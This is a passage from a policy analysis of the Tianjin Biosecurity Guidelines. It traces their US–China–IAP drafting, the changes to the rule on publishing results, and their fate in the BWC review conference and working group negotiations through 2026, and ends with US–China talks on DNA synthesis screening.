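The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* lists the US State Department's Office of Foreign Consequence Management as the project's supporter, which usually means that it provided money. Wang and colleagues write that the Chinese Foreign Ministry also supported the work. It is unclear how closely diplomats were involved. According to Xue, Chinese officials stayed in the background and left the drafting to scientists and think tanks so that the guidelines would not look too much like the work of states.

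In Xue's view, the IAP also mediated, offsetting differences between Chinese and American ideas about how to govern biosecurity. Elsewhere in the article, Xue writes that the United States and other Western countries concentrate on emergencies, homeland security and their interests abroad, while China focuses more on public health, epidemics and drug-resistant microbes.

This contrast seems unlikely to have caused trouble in a text about the conduct of scientists, and Xue does not cite any clause that the two sides disagreed on. The InterAcademy Partnership describes its role as drafting, editing and planning, and does not mention mediation. Still, each side may have found it easier to accept wording from McGrath than from the other side.

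#### Conflicting numbers

Published accounts differ on how many people and meetings were involved. The two workshops are well documented. Xue reports more than 30 rounds of consultation but does not list them. That figure is consistent with the two workshops if it includes drafting calls and exchanges of comments.

The Johns Hopkins center counts 15 countries and Wang and colleagues count 16, perhaps because only one of them included a host country. Most accounts mention four continents, but the Johns Hopkins slides give five, possibly because the Americas can be counted as one continent or two.

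Unlike the other sources, the Chinese ambassador's letter to the United Nations refers to scientists from 21 countries. The April workshop had 21 experts, so somebody probably mistook the number of experts for the number of countries. China may also have counted wider consultations, but no published list supports the higher figure.

### The ten principles

The final text appears in China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021). It is no longer a model code. It offers principles that institutions and governments can use when they write or revise codes of their own:

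1. Ethical standards: respect human life and use biology for peaceful purposes.
2. Laws and norms: know and follow the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. Responsible conduct of research: act with integrity and take measures against misuse.
4. Respect for research participants: protect the welfare of human and non-human subjects.
5. Research process management: identify and manage risks at every stage.
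6. Education and training: keep scientists trained, with regular teaching on ethics.
7. Research findings dissemination: weigh benefits against harms when publishing.
8. Public engagement: explain the science, including its risks.
9. Role of institutions: monitor and reduce risks, and train staff.
10. International cooperation: work with scientists abroad and share good practice in biosecurity.

The definition of "scientists" includes people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological research. The preamble now cites the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in place of Xi's slogan. In the article on international exchange, the 2016 code called for ways to share the achievements of bioscience through the United Nations, but the final text mentions only sharing best practices in biosecurity.

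#### How the rule on publication changed

The principle on publishing results changed more than most. Article 6 of the 2016 code called for limits or a ban on sharing results that non-state actors might abuse or that threatened public health. This could cover, for example, a way to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Article 8 added that institutions should vet research before publication. The unofficial English translation uses the term "censorship mechanism" for this, although the Chinese term, *shenhe*, is closer to "review".

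Under the final text, the scientists and the journal should "strike a balance" between maximising benefits and minimising harm. They should publicise the useful aspects of the work and reduce the risks of publishing it. Institutions should monitor risks in research and its dissemination, but the text does not specifically call for review before publication.

The ban was the strongest provision in the Chinese draft, but much ordinary microbiology might help a terrorist in some way, and the draft did not say who would decide which work was banned. The final wording doesn't say who decides either, or how much risk is too much, so a scientist who badly wants to publish can easily conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

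Other changes were improvements. The final text gives journals their own responsibility and covers deliberate misuse by anyone. The ban in the 2016 code had singled out non-state actors, an odd limit for a text written under a treaty about states' weapons. More surprisingly, the Chinese draft included a phrase about balancing public security against "the freedom of research and speech", which is missing from the version written with the Americans.

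The three organisations have not published their drafts or the experts' comments, so there is no way to know who asked for these changes. The new format may partly explain them, because a ban fits better in a code than in guidelines for writing codes. People in Tianjin do not seem to have fully taken in the change. In 2024 Xue still summarised the seventh principle as including the ban on spreading dangerous results, apparently following the older code.

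### Why the work could continue

The guidelines are voluntary, and neither country had to change a law, open a laboratory or accept inspections. They focus on intentional misuse, in line with the BWC, with only a closing remark that preventing unintentional harm is equally important. This focus let the drafters avoid the dispute over Covid-19, which was largely about a possible accident, whether or not they chose it for that reason.

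Working online meant that nobody needed a visa or a flight, and a video call about ethics did not involve exporting anything to a listed university. It was probably also easier to bring together experts from 15 countries online than in Tianjin. But the participants lost the dinners and corridor conversations in which people on opposite sides often speak most openly.

The IAP's involvement made the text international, so the US government could support it without appearing to sign up to a Chinese initiative. This helped because neither government wanted the project to stop. The Tianjin centre depended on the Foreign Ministry's goodwill, and the Johns Hopkins team had State Department support. Xue writes of a "tacit understanding" between the two countries on this subject, which lasted even as their relations worsened.

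The State Department's two roles show the American half of that understanding. The department has a seat on the committee that put Tianjin University on the Entity List, and one of its offices supported a project with the university the following year. The committee adds names by majority vote, so the department may have opposed the listing. It may also have seen no contradiction, since the government was restricting exports to the university over stolen chip technology and had stated no complaint about its biosecurity work.

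## What governments did with the result, and where the talks went next

Two months after the IAP endorsed the guidelines, China began asking other governments to adopt them. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, introduced the text to BWC members in Geneva in early September 2021, with Pakistan's support, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. China set out its argument for the guidelines in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (2021), which the ministry put online on 22 September.

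The next day Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, sent the guidelines to the Secretary-General. He asked in his letter, which is a UN document, that they go to the General Assembly under three agenda items, on disarmament, the BWC, and science for sustainable development. The letter bound nobody, because members don't vote on a letter or have to answer it, but it put the text on record with every UN member under the names of a Chinese and an American university. Zhang mentioned the IAP only as an endorser, although it had helped write the guidelines.

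His figure of 21 countries is higher than in most accounts, but it may be correct. In their 2022 article, which the InterAcademy Partnership also put online, Gronvall and colleagues write that the drafters heard from experts in more than 20 countries on six continents.

### The review conference of 2022

The BWC's members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The conference's endorsement would have been the strongest official backing the treaty's members could give the guidelines, though it would not have made them binding.

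At a preparatory meeting in April 2022, China and Pakistan made two requests in a paper that Brazil co-sponsored. They wanted the conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage their use. They also wanted members to spend part of the next few years' meetings comparing their experience of spreading the guidelines, and to report the results to the following review conference. The second request might have done more good, since the comparison would have shown whether anyone was using the guidelines.

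The Americans lobbied for the same outcome. Gronvall presented the guidelines to the preparatory meeting on 4 April and told delegates that scientists' awareness of biosecurity still had gaps despite many earlier efforts, according to her statement for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022). Cicero spoke at the conference itself, which opened on 28 November. In the full version of her statement, the center urged members to endorse the guidelines and then work out how to implement them. It also advised them to strengthen the treaty one measure at a time instead of waiting for a comprehensive package.

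Gronvall and colleagues based their case for endorsement on the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. They thought these had succeeded partly because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the chemical weapons treaty, supported them. The comparison is weak because that organisation has a large staff and its own inspectors, whereas the BWC had a support unit of three people. Even an endorsed text would have depended on governments and universities to promote it.

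The conference ended on 16 December 2022 with a final document that did not mention the guidelines. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that endorsing the guidelines had broad support, but that negotiators removed the endorsement in an attempt to reach consensus. They also removed a planned database on assistance to members and all references to gender. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives a similar account. It calls the loss of the guidelines unfortunate and notes that a reference to Covid-19 was also removed.

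Neither account names a country that objected. It was probably not the United States, which Guthrie later said had advocated endorsement at that conference. Perhaps no country objected to the guidelines themselves. The members were divided over Russian allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and they dropped the conference's usual political declaration and article-by-article review of the treaty. A delegation trying to save something larger could easily have given up a sentence about voluntary guidelines.

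China's Foreign Ministry presented the conference as a success. On 19 December its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that the guidelines "put forward by China" had received wide support, according to CGTN's *China to further advance global biosecurity governance*. Her statement agrees with Guthrie's account, but CGTN's report of her remarks leaves out the removal and the guidelines' American and IAP co-authors.

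The guidelines still appear in some official documents outside the treaty. The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and other organisations, links to them in its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), alongside WHO publications and US government guidance on DNA synthesis. The link may help more laboratories find the guidelines, though it is much less than an endorsement.

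### How one government can block a sentence

The 2022 conference also set up a working group, open to all members, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. China got the guidelines into the group's draft report, so their official status now depends on these negotiations.

The group works by consensus. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, puts a paragraph on a screen and asks whether delegations can accept it. Silence counts as agreement. If any delegation objects, the paragraph stays open, and a majority cannot outvote the objector. On 20 August 2026, for example, the US delegate praised the progress on a paragraph about international cooperation, then said that the United States was "not prepared to agree to this text", and Meyer moved on to the next paragraph, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

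Delegates track progress by colour. Green text is formally agreed, yellow text is agreed only in informal talks, and the rest is still open. Members can reopen even green text until they accept the whole report, so each government has a reason to hold back on minor points until it sees what it will get on the major ones.

When a government blocks a proposal, other delegations can retaliate by opposing text it wants, and a government that objects too often risks blame if the whole negotiation fails. But blocking the guidelines carries little risk, because few governments besides China are likely to give up anything important to save them.

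### The American change of position

By October 2025, the proposed wording was already weaker than what China and Pakistan had asked for in 2022. In the BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), Meyer proposed that members "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use".

The United States rejected the paragraph on 8 December 2025 because it could not agree to endorse these guidelines without mentioning others. Guthrie, who reports this in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), cites it as an example of how domestic political changes affect what delegations say in Geneva. Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president that January.

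The complaint seemed reasonable. Meyer's draft called the guidelines "one of" several models but named no others, although WHO had published its own framework for responsible life science in 2022. Delegates could easily have fixed this by naming a few other models in the sentence.

They did not settle the matter that way. The group met again in February 2026 and made only modest progress, according to CBW Events (2026). When it reconvened on 17 August, the United States proposed deleting the sentence altogether. The draft now said that members would "acknowledge" the guidelines. Guthrie records the other positions in CBW Events' *WG9* (2026):

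- Iran wanted members to "take note" of the guidelines instead.
- China pointed out that earlier text had said "endorse", and said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go.
- Russia described itself as "tangentially opposed" to the US position, which presumably means that it wanted to keep some mention of them.

In diplomacy, to endorse a text is to approve it, while in UN usage "take note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. "Acknowledge" falls somewhere in between, so China had already given up much of what it wanted in 2022. Guthrie does not explain why Iran, which often sides with China in these talks, wanted to weaken the sentence further.

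He gives no American reason for the deletion either. Adding other guidelines would have addressed the complaint of December 2025, so either the US position had hardened or that complaint was never the main problem. The sentence would not oblige anyone to do anything, so it is hard to imagine an objection to its substance. More likely, the Trump administration did not want a treaty document to credit a text named after a Chinese city.

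But the United States also objected alone on matters that had little to do with China. On 18 August it was the only country to oppose letting donors other than member states pay into a planned trust fund, and the only one that would not accept wording about gender and geographical balance among scientific experts. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the Americans had not made their concerns about the fund clear, and that national policy seemed to have changed. Their objection to the guidelines could be part of a broader shift. The US government was now trying to remove a text whose drafting the State Department had supported five years earlier.

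On the first afternoon, Meyer invited delegations to a smaller meeting to resolve the blocked paragraphs, but he reported back that it had made no progress. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates not to blame instructions from their capitals, saying that everyone in the room except Switzerland had a capital. He then sent them home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious.

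The remaining four days went better, but Guthrie's reports on them do not mention the guidelines. Pakistan, which had long co-sponsored the guidelines, led the small group on science and technology. The results Guthrie reports from that group concern a planned body to review scientific developments. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or informally. The sentence on the guidelines was probably in the part they had not agreed on.

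That left five working days in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned his colleagues that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He said that artificial intelligence and other advances were making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

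If the members agree on a report, it goes to the next review conference, due in 2027. Otherwise, the guidelines fail along with the rest of the comprehensive package, even if the United States has dropped its objection. The Johns Hopkins center warned of this risk in 2022.

### Other channels between the two countries

The two centres were still working together in 2022, when their staff wrote the joint article and promoted the guidelines at international conferences. It is unclear how much contact they have had since. Two other unofficial channels cover many of the same topics.

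The older series, which brought Zhang and Xue to Harbin in 2019, began in 2015. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine run it with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's disease control centre and other Chinese institutions. The National Academies' *U.S. - China Bilateral Dialogue* describes it as mainly for people who work with dangerous pathogens. Current and former directors of American maximum-containment laboratories have met their Chinese counterparts, along with virologists and former military biodefence experts. They compare how they manage such laboratories and arrange research partnerships. The Academies list the series as "in progress" but give no recent meeting dates, so it may be less active than the label suggests.

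The newer channel is closer to what Tianjin and Johns Hopkins were doing. It consists of Track II talks between the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA chaired the talks. More than 20 experts met online on 2 April 2024 (NTI, 2024). They spent part of the meeting defining key terms, a sensible start given the ambiguity of *shengwu anquan*, and compared how the two countries govern dual-use research.

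A second online meeting followed on 14 and 15 January 2025. By then the agenda included screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting AI tools for biology from misuse, and training younger specialists, according to NTI (2025). The group met in person in Beijing that November, which the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins teams could not do while writing the guidelines.

NTI describes the participants in Beijing as experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations but names only the two chairs. It did the same in its notices on the earlier meetings. Scholars from Tianjin would have been obvious invitees, but it is unclear whether any took part.

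#### The joint statement

The Beijing meeting led NTI and CACDA to issue their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026. Some of its seven recommendations are much more specific than anything in the Tianjin Guidelines.

Many laboratories order custom DNA from DNA synthesis companies instead of making it themselves. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. NTI and CACDA want governments to make both checks mandatory, in line with each country's own laws. The Tianjin Guidelines do not recommend any particular check.

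Another recommendation is about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. Nobody has made one, but scientists worry that a mirror bacterium could spread unchecked because immune systems might fail to recognise it. NTI and CACDA say that such organisms "should never be created" and call for national and international frameworks to guard against them. Relman had argued in 2019 for ruling out some projects altogether, and an American and a Chinese organisation have now agreed that creating mirror life should be ruled out.

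The recommendation on AI is vaguer. The two organisations ask for investment in "technical guardrails" on AI tools for biology, but don't explain what the guardrails should prevent or who should test them. They also want experts from different countries to write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research, which governments could consult when making their own decisions.

The statement focuses on misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists. Americans and Chinese can discuss this comfortably because neither side has to bring up the other government's laboratories. Like the guidelines, the statement is not binding, and only two organisations signed it.

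#### A possible place in official talks

DNA screening may have a better chance than the other recommendations of reaching government negotiators. In an article for NTI calling for mandatory screening, Wormuth notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated after a summit between Trump and Xi that the two countries would begin talks. She argues that many companies already screen their orders, but that voluntary measures leave dangerous gaps.

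A commentary in ChinaTalk proposes putting the screening of DNA orders on the agenda of the planned US–China talks on AI. If only American companies had to screen, a customer could send a suspicious order to a supplier in a more permissive country. Screening is also fairly easy to verify, and most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. These are good reasons to start with screening, though they leave open how either government would check the other's companies.

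### The Tianjin centre's work on DNA screening

Zhang and his colleagues have been studying the Chinese side of this problem. On 23 October 2025, a few weeks before the NTI–CACDA meeting in Beijing, Zhang gave an online talk for the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore. Poh Lian Lim, who leads that centre's work on biological risk, moderated. According to the announcement in the *ACHS Webinar Series*, the talk would cover how the Tianjin centre raises awareness of dual-use risks and develops policies to address them. The announcement mentioned unintentional misuse as well as deliberate abuse, a wider scope than the guidelines have.

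Zhang's slides, *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025), divide the centre's work into domestic policy and law, technical solutions, global collaboration, and education. Under technical solutions, Zhang presented a survey of China's DNA synthesis industry and work on screening tools. One slide dates the survey from September 2004 to March 2025, but 2004 is probably a typo for 2024. He put China's market for synthetic DNA at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the global total of 7.16 billion. With a share that large, weak screening in China could undermine strict rules elsewhere.

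A month before the talk, Zhang and two co-authors made the case for screening to Chinese scientists in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025). They argue that regulators can no longer rely only on fixed lists of dangerous organisms, because researchers increasingly use synthetic DNA to make genes and microbes that don't fit existing categories, and AI is speeding this up. They want new tools to supplement the lists and perhaps gradually replace them.

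They describe screening as a shared platform on which regulators, DNA suppliers, equipment makers and users could monitor risky orders in real time. They credit the idea to the United States, which issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010 and later combined industry self-regulation with mandatory screening for federally funded projects. The platform could catch a customer who splits a suspicious order among several companies, but it would require those companies to share commercially sensitive information with regulators, and probably with each other. That would be much harder to arrange across the US–China border than within either country.
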